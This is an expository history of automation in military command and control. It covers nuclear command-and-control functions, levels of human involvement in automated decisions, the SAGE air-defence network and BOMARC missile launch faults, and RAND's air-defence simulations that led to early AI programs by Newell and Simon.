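# Humans and machines in military command and control: automating perception, reasoning and control when time is short

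## What command and control is, and which of its tasks machines perform

Command and control is the military term for the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander learns what is happening, decides what to do, and directs forces. Since the early 1950s, armed forces have handed parts of that work to computers, usually because aircraft and missiles left people too little time to do all of it themselves. Machines now detect and track objects, estimate what those objects are, propose responses and steer weapons.

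The Pentagon defines command and control as a designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022). *Command and Control*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, reproduces a fuller definition that also includes the personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures the commander uses. In *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, Coleman (2022), writing as commander of a US Air Force wing that specialises in the subject, calls command the authority to tell someone what to do, and control the act of telling them. The people or systems that exercise control often act on the commander's behalf without holding any authority themselves. A computer can therefore work out and transmit a large share of a force's instructions, such as which fighters should meet which intruder,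 while an officer retains command.

### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear weapons have their own command and control apparatus, called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It comprises the sensors, computers, links and procedures through which a government detects nuclear attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the President can authorise their use. The US equipment is old and grew piece by piece. According to some estimates cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it includes about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

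The Pentagon divides the work into five functions, which Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, set out:

- Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information on friendly and adversary forces and on events of interest.
- Planning means preparing and revising options for using nuclear weapons and other forces.
- Decision-making covers the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons.
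- Force direction puts a decision into effect, including a decision to stop or to disable weapons, and prevents unauthorised use.
- Force management covers the assignment, training, deployment and maintenance of the forces.

In a crisis, Cortino and Murphy expect these to blur together as leaders work against the clock with conflicting reports in front of them.

American officials also require the whole system to meet what they call the "always/never" requirement. A President's launch order must always get through, whatever the state of the network, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. Meeting one demand tends to make the other harder to meet. A computer that composes and sends an order within seconds helps meet the first, but that speed endangers the second if the warning behind the order was false.

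Most of these systems also serve conventional forces. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, call this the entanglement problem. An adversary may be unable to tell whether an action is conventional or nuclear. Entanglement is one reason the nuclear and conventional histories of automation are hard to separate.

### Four functions, each with its own degree of automation

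The work that armed forces have tried to automate falls roughly into perception (finding out what is there), reasoning (judging what it means and what to do) and control (making a machine follow the intended course). This is the engineer's sense of "control", which is narrower than the sense in "command and control".

The human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a finer division in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They split any such task into four functions, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Perception covers acquiring information and the beginning of the analysis, reasoning covers the rest of the analysis and the selection, and control is carrying out the decision. Their main point was that designers can automate each function to a different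 degree, so there is no single answer to whether a system is automated.

When an aircraft flies towards a defended coast, acquisition means sending out radar pulses and receiving echoes, some from the aircraft and some from waves, birds and rain. With little automation, an operator watches a screen and picks out the moving spot. In a highly automated system, a computer discards the unwanted echoes and points the radar where it predicts the next echo from the aircraft will come from.

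Analysis begins when a person or a program joins successive echoes into a track, a running record of one object with its estimated position, speed and identity. Position and speed can be calculated geometrically, but identity is harder to establish. The defenders may send a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, compare the track with airline schedules, or check whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. A missing reply proves little, because the aircraft may be civilian, or friendly with broken equipment. A label such as "hostile" on a screen is therefore an inference, much less certain than the position beside it.

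The defenders must then choose whether to ignore the aircraft, warn it by radio, send a fighter to look at it, or shoot. A computer may list these options, rank them, recommend one, or pick one. An officer may carry out the decision by telephoning an airfield, or a launcher may turn, fire and guide its missile automatically.

Parasuraman and colleagues graded the automation of choosing and acting on a ten-level scale that Sheridan had developed with William Verplank in the 1970s. At level 1 the person gets no help. From levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full list of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. Software that goes no further than level 4 is a decision support system, because the formal decision stays with a person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited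 time. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ only in whether and when it tells the person.

In American nuclear command, software already works in all four functions. Saltini and colleagues list algorithms that characterise a possible threat from raw sensor data, programs that present options and their consequences to leaders, and others that compose an authenticated launch message once a person has decided. None of these programs makes the launch decision, but the person who does relies on information that software has assembled, and may not know how it was assembled. Retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that nuclear decision-makers may not realise that AI in neighbouring intelligence or conventional systems has shaped what they believe.

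### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

People who argue about military automation mostly use simpler terms. With a human in the loop (level 5), the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop (level 6), the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it in time. With humans out of the loop, also called full automation (the levels above 6), the machine selects and carries out the action with no further human step.

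The Pentagon has its own categories for weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches "semi-autonomous" roughly to in the loop and "operator-supervised" to on the loop, while an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. The match is loose because a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group of targets that an operator has chosen, and the group can change after the choice. In the article's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation sighted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the original approval still covers a search for each of them.

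The same hardware can also fall into more than one category. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each engagement. Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because people choose to let it act alone.

US policy does not require a human in the loop for every weapon, the political scientist Michael Horowitz writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), although officials often speak as if it did. The Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that leaves room for a supervisor with a veto, or for less human involvement than that. The stated policy for nuclear weapons is stricter. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy,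 the US government committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a President's decision.

### What a veto is worth

The value of a person's right to approve or stop an action depends on how much time and evidence they have to decide. Suppose, using round numbers, that a radar detects an incoming aircraft 40 kilometres away, closing at 250 metres per second. The defenders want to hit it before it comes within 10 kilometres, where it could release its own weapons, and their missile takes 10 seconds to fly that distance.

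| Seconds after detection | Distance of aircraft | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 km | The radar picks up the first echo |
| 20 | 35 km | The computer has a steady track |
| 70 | 22.5 km | Radio calls and identity checks end without an answer |
| 75 | 21 km | The computer recommends firing |
| 110 | 12.5 km | Last moment to launch |
| 120 | 10 km | The defending missile reaches the aircraft |

The officer has 35 seconds between the recommendation and the last useful moment. That is short, but enough for one more radio call or a question to another radar station.

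If the aircraft is instead a low-flying missile that appears over the horizon at 24 kilometres, travelling at 600 metres per second, it will arrive in 40 seconds. To hit it 3 kilometres out, the defenders must launch by about the 32nd second, so they don't have time for the 75 seconds of tracking and checking. They drop the radio calls and let the computer produce a track and a label in, say, 20 seconds. The officer keeps the veto and has 12 seconds to use it.

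The officer loses information as well as time. The radio calls were dropped because they were the slowest step, but they were also the only source of information that did not come through the radar and its computer. Without them, the officer can examine only the label on the machine's display. Even with ten minutes, an officer in that position could do little more than agree, or refuse without a reason.

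Even when people have time to consider a machine's advice, they may trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Shanahan expects it to be worst in a crisis, under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Experimenters have found both, so telling officers to trust the computer less (or more) is not a general solution. It makes one error less likely and the other more likely, unless officers can tell good advice from bad.

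The means of checking is usually a second source, which helps only if it does not fail together with the first. A common-mode failure is one fault that makes several safeguards fail or give wrong results when they were assumed to be independent. If two officers check an incoming aircraft on separate screens, but both screens use the same track with a wrong altitude, the second check increases confidence without adding any information.

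The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes American attack warning as a process of four steps. Sensors detect and report an event; staff and computers combine the reports with intelligence; operators check the automated displays by holding voice conferences with the sensor sites; and a senior commander judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress. To guard against false alarms, the rule throughout is to seek two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as a satellite that detects a rocket's heat and a radar that receives an echo from it. Rain or a flock of birds may cause a false radar detection, but is very unlikely to produce the infrared flare of a launch at the same moment. The rule protects against sensor errors, but not against a fault in a computer or link that carries both reports.

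### Why speed spreads

At any scale, the time available to respond to an attack is the weapon's distance divided by its speed. People need about as long to read, ask and think as they did in 1950, so faster weapons leave less time to spare. Once none is left, a defender must detect the attack further away, find a way to survive it, or give the slow steps to machines. An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in less than thirty minutes, which leaves a President little time to spare. Planners reason similarly about conventional war. The Congressional Research Service reports that Pentagon officials have argued that future conflicts may require decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds, while the current process takes days. Sceptical analysts it cites ask how much a human would have to do with decisions made at that pace, and whether less human involvement is appropriate.

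Automation on one side can also reduce the time the other side has to respond, even if nobody builds a faster weapon. Suppose one country cuts the interval between deciding on an attack and launching it from an hour to ten minutes. Its rival used to have most of an hour to notice preparations, consult and make inquiries, but must now plan for ten minutes. The obvious solution is to automate its own warning and response. The first country then faces an opponent that reacts sooner and checks less, which gives the first country a reason to hurry too. Automated searching adds to the pressure. Shanahan argues that if AI could reliably find mobile missile launchers and submerged submarines, their owner would lose confidence that these forces would survive to retaliate, and the temptation to strike first would grow.

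However, a program that identifies an attack in one minute instead of five leaves four more minutes for thought. Saltini and colleagues describe the existing decision support software as a response to the conflict between careful deliberation and short missile flight times. Shanahan also accepts that better early warning could be stabilising, though he thinks the risks of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. The disagreement is largely about how the saved minutes are used. Leaders can use them to check the warning, or their staffs can plan around a quicker response until there is no extra time left.

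Which of these happens depends a good deal on whether a government believes it could still retaliate after a first strike. The United States keeps aircraft that can relay a President's orders, and even launch land-based missiles, if the control centres on the ground are lost. A government that trusts such arrangements can wait to see whether a doubtful alarm is real, but one that doesn't will lean towards launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an attack before the enemy's warheads arrive. The quality of the machine's evidence matters most under that policy.

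## SAGE: computers in air defence, 1949–1963

The United States Air Force built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) network in the 1950s to find Soviet bombers and steer fighters and missiles towards them. SAGE was the first military programme to run a major mission with a large digital computer in real time, so the machine had to finish each calculation while the answer could still affect the battle.

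### Why plotting by hand was too slow

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about three years earlier than American intelligence had expected. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's history of SAGE, news soon followed that the Soviet Union also had aircraft able to reach the United States over the Arctic. MIT set up the laboratory in 1951 to design new air defences.

The existing defences were a network of about 70 radar stations in the wartime style, known as the Manual System. The engineer John Jacobs (1986), in his memoir *The SAGE Air Defense System*, describes operators who watched a radar screen for spots of light and telephoned neighbouring stations about aircraft passing between them. Others stood on scaffolding behind a transparent plastic map and marked the aircraft's positions in grease pencil.

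A station could follow a few intruders this way. But an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second is 15 kilometres past a pencil mark made a minute earlier. If a radar sweeps the sky every 15 seconds, a hundred bombers within range of three radars produce 1,200 reports a minute, and the planners were considering raids of up to 1,000 aircraft. They also needed to stop nearly all of them, because even half a dozen nuclear bombers getting through would be a catastrophe. The historian Paul Edwards, on a panel transcribed in The Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), said that the best air defence on record, in the Battle of Britain, stopped about 10% of the attacking planes, which was enough to win against conventional bombs.

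George Valley, an MIT physicist on an Air Force advisory board, visited a radar station after the Soviet test and was appalled. The committee he then led called the defences "lame, purblind and idiot-like". Its members worked out that a high-flying bomber could detect a radar before the radar detected the bomber, and could then drop below the beam for about the last tenth of its journey. Because the horizon hides low aircraft from a distant radar, the defenders would need many radars close together, which would produce many more reports than before, and only a central computer could combine them in time.

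Computer manufacturers dismissed Valley as a crackpot. But at MIT, the engineer Jay Forrester was building Whirlwind, an unusually fast computer originally intended to run a flight simulator for the Navy. In September 1950, a radar near Boston detected a passing aircraft and sent the data by telephone line to Whirlwind, which displayed the result. The first SAGE direction centre opened at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey on 1 July 1958.

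### From an echo to an interception

Each direction centre was a four-storey concrete building from which the Air Force defended one sector of the country. Its computer, the AN/FSQ-7, took up a whole floor. In about 1957 three of the designers, Everett, Zraket and Bennington, in *Sage*, gave these figures:

| Feature | Designers' figure |
|---|---|
| Air-defence program | 75,000 instructions |
| Speed | About 75,000 instructions a second |
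| Fast memory (magnetic cores) | 8,192 words of 32 bits |
| Slower storage (magnetic drums) | About 150,000 words |
| Incoming data | Over 10,000 bits a second |
| Display cycle | About 200 different displays every 2.5 seconds |
| Vacuum tubes | Almost 60,000 |
| People using it | Over 100 officers and airmen |

Each instruction took up one word, so the program was about nine times the size of the fast memory. Later counts of 250,000 or 500,000 lines probably include the software for testing and for producing other programs, which made up about three-quarters of the code, according to Lincoln Laboratory. The computer kept the program on the drums, copied one block at a time into the fast memory, ran it, and wrote the updated data back. It ran every routine at least once a minute, and many of them every few seconds. A second, identical computer stood by to take over if the first failed. Lincoln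 Laboratory says both were down at the same time for less than four hours a year.

Suppose a radar on Cape Cod picks up an unknown aircraft. Equipment at the radar site turns the echo into a digital message and sends it over a telephone line at 1,300 pulses a second. Circuits at the direction centre collect the pulses until the message is complete, then write it into the first free slot on a drum. They add a time marker because the computer may not read the message for several seconds, and the aircraft moves more than a kilometre in five seconds.

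Each radar measures an aircraft's distance and direction from itself, so two radars report different values for the same aircraft. The program therefore converts both reports into positions on one flat map of the sector, correcting for the curvature of the earth. To save time, the machine processes the two map coordinates at once, as the two halves of a 32-bit word.

If the conversion is right, reports from both radars fall along one path, and the program joins them into a single track. Soon after the McGuire centre opened, however, each aircraft produced two or more tracks. Engineers suspected that the computer had the wrong location for a radar. They found and corrected errors in the survey data, but the extra tracks remained. The error came from a second antenna on top of each radar's main one, which received coded replies from friendly aircraft and pointed in a slightly different direction.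 The programmers had included a correction for the difference, Jacobs writes, but had given it a plus sign instead of a minus, so the program doubled the error instead of removing it.

The track then appears on the operators' screens. Each operator chooses which categories to see, such as hostile tracks, but the computer can force an urgent display onto the screen. A smaller tube shows information such as the weather at several airbases, or why the computer rejected the operator's last instruction. Operators select an aircraft by pointing a light-sensing gun at its track on the screen.

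Operators in another room tried to identify the aircraft, using flight plans that arrived by teletype and any coded reply. Mistaking a friendly aircraft for a hostile one, or the reverse, could have serious consequences. Jacobs tells of Joseph Lee, an officer who during the Second World War mistook a formation heading for New York for German bombers and sent up whatever aircraft he had. The formation was made up of US Navy amphibians returning from a secret mission. The false alarm caused so much havoc along the East Coast that the Army ordered its staff to label all threatening-looking aircraft as friendly. This rule would have prevented further false alarms, but it would also have prevented warning of a real attack. Lee later advised the designers of SAGE on its operating procedures.

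If the operators declare the track hostile, senior officers assign it to a weapons director, who decides what to send against it and hands the interception to an intercept director. The computer calculates where the interceptor can meet the bomber and keeps updating the interceptor's course. At first a controller read the course instructions to the pilot over the radio. Later a data link sent them to a display in the cockpit. In one trial, Whirlwind sent them straight to the autopilot of a B-26, whose pilot let it complete the interception.

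Les Earnest, an engineer who helped connect weapons to SAGE, told the Computer Museum History Center panel that one contractor had built the link's transmitter and another its receiver. They had agreed on the number of bits for each item, but nobody had specified which end of a number to send first, so one of them had to redesign its equipment. Early versions of the guidance program also did not account for the room an aircraft needs to turn.

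### What the designers left to people

Everett and colleagues kept people in SAGE partly for practical reasons. Operators passed on the computer's output by telephone or radio wherever an automatic link was unnecessary, too expensive or not feasible. They could also recognise certain patterns faster, and interpret them better, than any computer of the time. Their most important work was tactical judgement, including identifying aircraft and committing weapons.

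Perception was therefore highly automated, while people made the final identification and chose the response. Earnest said that launching a weapon always took two people, because the weapons director had to designate the target and the intercept director had to launch. Edwards added that the designers had at least considered launches without human intervention. This fits the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider's later view that semi-automatic systems were attempts at full automation that had fallen short.

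These people depended on the computer even for their own judgements. Everett and colleagues thought its ability to filter and summarise the air picture for each operator was as important as its ability to store it all. An operator who doubted a track could check the tracking program by calling up radar data. But the data and the track had both come through the same machine and coordinate conversion, so a mistake like the one at McGuire could affect everything on the screen.

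### Two faults in the BOMARC missile

The weapons SAGE controlled included BOMARC, a pilotless interceptor that could carry a high-explosive or nuclear warhead. A rocket lifted it off the ground, and a ramjet then carried it at high altitude until it was near its target, where it found the bomber with its own radar and dived at it. The missiles were kept in hardened shelters. When SAGE sent a launch command by land line, the shelter's roof rolled back and the missile was raised upright. It then launched if it had received a complete set of guidance commands.

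*SAGE-BOMARC risks* (Earnest, 1989) describes two faults that Earnest's colleagues found in this arrangement in the late 1950s. Both faults lay between the two officers and the missile, where neither officer could prevent them.

The first fault was in a test feature. Boeing's engineers had added a switch that let technicians send simulated launch commands and check that a missile's electronics responded correctly, while the equipment blocked the launch itself. One of Earnest's colleagues noticed that a missile stayed ready to fire after the test. If technicians turned the switch from "test" back to "operate" without first resetting each missile separately, all the missiles they had tested would immediately rise and launch. Boeing changed the design soon after hearing of the fault.

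The second fault emerged when Earnest had to satisfy a government board that nuclear warheads would be safe on the next version of BOMARC. He had to show that equipment failure was extremely unlikely to launch a missile on any given day, and that no deranged person could launch one alone. Two telephone lines carried the launch commands to each site by different routes, so that a single blast or breakdown was less likely to cut both. A box at the site monitored the main line and switched to the spare if the main one failed. If the spare had failed too, the box stayed connected to it. The amplifiers boosted whatever noise was on the line, and the equipment interpreted the noise as a stream of random bits.

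Random bits will eventually form any given message. Earnest's team calculated that it would take a little over two minutes, on average, for them to form a fire command for one of the missiles. Earnest gives neither the length of the command nor the speed of the line, but a simple example comes close to the team's figure. It rests on two assumptions:

- The fire command is one particular pattern of 17 bits.
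- The noise produces 1,300 random bits a second, which is the rate that Everett and colleagues give for SAGE's fast digital lines in general.

There are 2^17, or 131,072, possible patterns of 17 bits, so any 17 random bits have a 1 in 131,072 chance of matching the command. Each new bit on the line completes another group of 17. The command therefore turns up about once in every 131,072 bits:

131,072 bits ÷ 1,300 bits per second ≈ 101 seconds

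A pattern can take longer to first appear if it overlaps with itself. The average wait is 134 seconds for an alternating pattern (0101...) and 202 seconds for 17 ones in a row. The team's figure is within this range, but that does not establish the real format, because if a site had 32 missiles, each with its own 22-bit command, one of them would also receive a fire command about every 100 seconds.

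A fire command alone could only raise the missile. To launch, the missile also needed commands for direction, speed and altitude, and it aborted if they did not all arrive within a limited time. If noise had a one in a hundred chance of producing each of these three commands in the time allowed, the chance of getting all three would be one in a million. Without the time limit, noise would eventually have produced every command needed for a launch. Earnest's team showed that noise was extremely unlikely to produce a full set of commands, and concluded that the fault did not threaten nuclear safety.

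Earnest recalled three decades later that, a couple of weeks after he reported the problem, both lines failed at a site in Maryland, near Washington, and a missile suddenly rose, began its launch sequence and then aborted. The Air Force put him in charge of a committee to correct the fault, and the committee made the box disconnect when both lines were bad.

The spare line protected the site if one line failed, but the designers had not made it safe to lose both. When both failed, the equipment meant to keep genuine orders flowing began to produce false ones. The two officers who had to consent to a launch were at the other end of the failed lines. An automatic check that the message was complete stopped the missile.

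### What the Air Force planned and what it built

The Air Force began cutting SAGE back before it was finished. According to Volmar's history of the programme, *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (2019), the Air Force planned in December 1955 to build 46 direction centres by 1961, for $1.161 billion. Within two years it had cut the number to 28, plus eight combat centres, the headquarters that would each oversee several sectors. It built 22 direction centres (other accounts give 23 or 24), three with a combat centre attached. By the time the last one opened in 1963, at North Bay in Ontario, the Air Force had closed five others, none more than four years old. Six centres stayed in service until 1983.

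By 1962 the programme cost $2 billion a year. Volmar cites an estimate of $11 billion for the whole project. Edwards puts the total at $4 billion to $12 billion in dollars of about 1960, but says it is hard to calculate.

### Whether it would have stopped a raid

The best published results come from the Cape Cod System, a smaller trial version of SAGE in New England. Between November 1955 and January 1956, 50 aircraft flew mock attacks on Boston. The defenders sent up 62 interceptors, of which 24 succeeded, so at least 26 attackers got through. By 1957 engineers had improved the tracking and interception methods, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports an interception rate of almost 100%, provided that the number of interceptions stayed within the system's capacity. The 1953 version could control ten interceptions at once. SAGE was built to defend against mass raids, which are also the attacks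 most likely to exceed such a limit.

These results are also weak evidence of how the system would perform against an enemy who jams the radars. A jammer broadcasts on the radar's own frequency and drowns out the echoes. On the screen, a bright line stretches from the centre to the edge, showing the jammer's direction but not its distance. Two radars can locate a single jammer at the point where their lines cross. With ten jammers, the lines from two radars can cross at up to 100 points, including 90 false ones that the engineers called ghosts. They tried tracking each crossing and discarding any that moved in ways no aircraft could. They also developed a more powerful method, but it cost too much to install. A programme to spread the radars across many frequencies, so that an attacker would need several jammers, was never completed.

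The engineers tested their defences against B-47 bombers carrying jammers, and for some time the jamming seemed to have little effect. Jacobs explains that the bomber's antenna was sending most of its energy towards the ground instead of towards the radars. The team eventually noticed and built a new antenna that produced strong jamming. Earnest recalled asking a radar specialist, in his first week at Lincoln Laboratory, what happened if the enemy jammed. The specialist replied, "Well, we shut down." Edwards says that people fudged many of the tests to make the system look as if it would work, and Earnest also recalled that staff programmed the exercises carefully to keep it from breaking down. The B-47 trials made SAGE look better than it was for a time because of an honest mistake, but they don't settle whether other tests were rigged.

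The direction centres were easy to destroy. MIT had recommended putting them underground, far from cities and military bases. The Pentagon chose concrete buildings above ground because they were cheaper, and the Air Force put many of them on its nuclear bomber bases, which an attacker would have bombed first. Earnest attributes the choice of those bases to the appeal of their officers' clubs. In 1961 the Air Force approved a network of smaller backup centres at radar sites, which could take over some of the work if a direction centre was lost.

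An alternative had been to depend less on the centres. The Air Force asked Earnest's group to study the F-109, a proposed fighter with a radar good enough to find bombers by itself. The group suggested scattering existing interceptors across civilian and military airfields and using the F-109's independence to keep a defence going even if SAGE was destroyed. According to Earnest, the Air Force had wanted the opposite conclusion. It had a colonel write a rebuttal and insisted that it go to everyone who requested the study.

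By then the Soviet Union was concentrating its spending on missiles, which SAGE could not intercept, and the large bomber fleet that the planners had feared never appeared. In the late 1950s the Air Force began planning centres hundreds of feet underground that might survive a missile attack, but it suspended the work in 1959 after digging had begun at only one site. Jacobs concedes that even the problem of low-flying bombers, which had led Valley's committee to call for a computer, was still unsolved.

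### Why it was built

The engineers defended SAGE largely for what they had learned from it. The project made magnetic-core memory practical, trained thousands of programmers and gave IBM the experience to become the world's largest computer manufacturer. Airline reservation and air traffic control systems later used the same techniques. James Wong, who led a programming team on SAGE, told the 1998 panel that for years people in the industry would say a new idea was "first done in SAGE". Earnest agreed that the technology was remarkable, but called SAGE a marvellous solution to the wrong problem.

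Edwards accepts most of the technical claims but doubts the military ones. Edwards thinks SAGE would probably have failed in a war, but that it worked as industrial policy, by paying for a new computer industry, and as ideology, by creating a lasting belief that technology could solve the problem of nuclear war. Edwards also notes that the Air Force did not want SAGE at first. Its doctrine was to destroy enemy bombers before they took off, which left little need for a defence at home. Civilian scientists, many from MIT, pushed the project through.

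Volmar objects that the industrial benefits are justifications after the fact. The Air Force did not pay for SAGE in order to train programmers, and nobody could have predicted those benefits when the work began. Volmar explains the decision with the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1972. In this model, problems and solutions circulate through an organisation independently. Decision-makers often match a solution to a problem because both happen to be available, and afterwards describe the problem as having come first. The RAND analyst Norman Kristy, who visited SAGE sites in 1963, reported hearing many times that the system "was designed backward", starting with a computer and then looking for a use for it.

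There is good evidence for this. By 1948 Forrester's group had already drawn up a 15-year, $2 billion plan for military computing, and Whirlwind was about to lose most of its Navy money when the Soviet Union tested its atomic bomb. According to Lincoln Laboratory's history, however, Valley's committee concluded that it needed a fast central computer, and Valley telephoned manufacturers, before he learned about Whirlwind. If so, the air defence problem created the need for a computer, and the garbage can model mainly explains why Whirlwind was chosen and why the money came so quickly. Jacobs gives some support to both views, writing that Whirlwind's rapid progress was part of the reason the committee recommended computers at all.

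Volmar also argues that it makes little sense to call SAGE a success or a failure, because the Air Force never defined either. Earnest makes much the same point from the engineers' side, saying that nobody had specified how well the system had to perform against a bomber attack. Without a requirement for what share of bombers SAGE had to stop, an exercise could expose particular defects but could not show that the system as a whole had failed.

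The Air Force then began nearly two dozen more computer projects, most of them descended in some way from SAGE. Earnest recalled that their specifications generally set no measurable level of performance either. The projects needed a common name, and between 1958 and 1962 officials settled on "command and control system". The American joint military dictionary had no entry for "command and control" in 1958, but the 1962 edition defined it.

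## From air-defence laboratories to artificial intelligence, 1951–1970

While MIT's engineers were designing SAGE to replace the old plotting rooms, a small group at RAND built a copy of one to find out what its crew could do. RAND was a research institute in Santa Monica, California, whose main customer was the Air Force. One member of the group, Allen Newell, later wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs. J. C. R. Licklider, who had also worked in air-defence research, wanted computers to work with people instead of replacing them, and in 1962 the Pentagon gave him a research budget.

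### A plotting room in a laboratory

RAND set up its Systems Research Laboratory in May 1951 at the suggestion of the psychologist John Kennedy. *The Story of SDD*, an internal history (Marzocco, 1956), lists the early staff as Kennedy, his fellow psychologists William Biel and Robert Chapman, and the mathematician Newell. They built a mock-up of the air-defence direction centre at Tacoma, Washington, and partial copies of three early-warning stations.

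Newell had already tried smaller experiments, in which four people solved a puzzle by passing messages. In *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg, 1991), he recalled that his subjects included the mathematicians Stephen Kleene and Lloyd Shapley, who worked out the best procedure in their heads and then followed it. He wanted a task too complicated for anyone to solve that way. The team therefore used real flight plans from the Tacoma area and prepared enough traffic to fill eight-hour shifts. The crew watched simulated radar screens, took telephone reports, looked for Soviet bombers among the ordinary flights and decided when to send up fighters.

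A crew of 28 college students ran the centre from February to June 1952. The task was too easy, and by the end they were defending their area well while playing word games and doing homework. The Air Force supplied military crews for the later runs, in 1953 and 1954. In those runs, the experimenters kept adding hostile and friendly aircraft as the crew improved.

Chapman (1957) reported in *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory* that the crews increased the load they could carry "several fold". They learned to tell important reports from unimportant ones and to take short cuts in processing them. Chapman attributed the improvement to practice under realistic conditions and to hearing the results afterwards. Newell recalled in 1991 that the Air Force's analysts had expected a centre to handle about 15 aircraft, and that the crew's capability rose "by orders of magnitude". Taken literally,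 that means at least a hundredfold increase, or 1,500 aircraft, which is more than the largest raid SAGE's planners were considering. Chapman's figure is safer because he gave it within three years of the last run.

Even a severalfold gain cast doubt on calculating a plotting room's capacity by adding up what each person could do. *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* (Chapman, Kennedy, Newell and colleagues, 1959) compared the crews to organisms and recommended designing such systems so that people could change how they worked.

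The result warrants caution. The experimenters had computed the traffic in advance, so the crew's actions barely affected what appeared on the screens, and staff worked out the fights between interceptors and bombers by hand. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historical study of the experiments, finds that the psychologists constantly had to intervene in the system they were supposed to be observing. A crew that copes by ignoring routine traffic could also miss an attacker that looks like routine traffic.

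The Air Defense Command wanted the training more than the theory. By 1954 it was asking for the programme at 152 sites, and by late 1956 the laboratory's staff of half a dozen had grown into a RAND division of more than 800 people. The division, which RAND later spun off as the System Development Corporation, also took on much of the programming for SAGE. Marzocco noted that SAGE increased both the number of people air defence needed and the skill each of them required.

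### From radar maps to symbols

Newell's job in the laboratory was to produce the radar pictures. He and Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer, used a calculator programmed with punched cards to work out where each aircraft should appear at each moment, and a printer turned the results into maps. The economist Herbert Simon met Newell at the laboratory in 1952. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) saw the maps as showing that computers could do more than arithmetic, because the printed characters stood for aircraft and their arrangement stood for positions in the sky.

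Newell's own account partly supports this. He told Norberg that, thanks to the radar job, he had never done any numerical computing. But he credited his "conversion" to a talk by Oliver Selfridge of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, who described a program that learned to recognise letters and other patterns. Newell said he saw at once how a computer could process symbols of any kind and adapt its behaviour. He explained this to Shaw that afternoon, then spent the weekend designing a program to model the people in an air-defence centre.

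The maps had prepared Newell for the idea, and the talk showed him what to do with it. Newell dated the talk to mid-November 1954, as does *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), but Simon put it in September. Both men were relying on memory and had a stake in the story. In a history of artificial intelligence, Newell (1983) warned readers that he was a partisan as well as a participant.

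Newell, Simon and Shaw then wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic and produced its first on 9 August 1956. It worked backwards from the statement to be proved towards statements already accepted as true, using rules of thumb, called heuristics, to choose which steps to try. It was a symbol-manipulating program, meaning one that works on symbols for objects, facts and goals, and not only on numbers.

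In 1957 Newell and Simon began to generalise the method. They studied a transcript of one person thinking aloud over logic problems and extracted a procedure they called means-ends analysis, which became the basis of their General Problem Solver. The program compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference, looks up an action that reduces that kind of difference, and applies it. If the action isn't yet possible, making it possible becomes a new goal.

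Here is how that would work for a very small air-defence problem. A fighter is at its base with an empty tank, the fuel truck is at the depot, and the goal is to have the fighter beside an intruder. A programmer has supplied this table:

| Action | Difference it removes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| FLY | Fighter is in the wrong place | Tank is full |
| REFUEL | Tank is empty | Truck is beside the fighter |
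| DRIVE | Truck is in the wrong place | None |

1. The fighter is in the wrong place, so the program selects FLY. The tank must be full, and it is empty. Filling it becomes the new goal.
2. The tank is empty, so the program selects REFUEL. The truck must be beside the fighter, and it is at the depot. Moving it becomes the next goal.
3. The truck is in the wrong place, so the program selects DRIVE, which has no condition. It records the truck as being at the base.
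4. REFUEL is now possible, and after it FLY. The goal is reached.

The finished plan is DRIVE, REFUEL, FLY, although the program chose those actions in the opposite order. It did no arithmetic. It also made no use of the words' meanings, and would produce the same plan if the programmer replaced "fighter" with "X17" throughout. The middle column keeps the search short. Without its guidance, ten possible actions would give a thousand sequences of three steps and a million of six.

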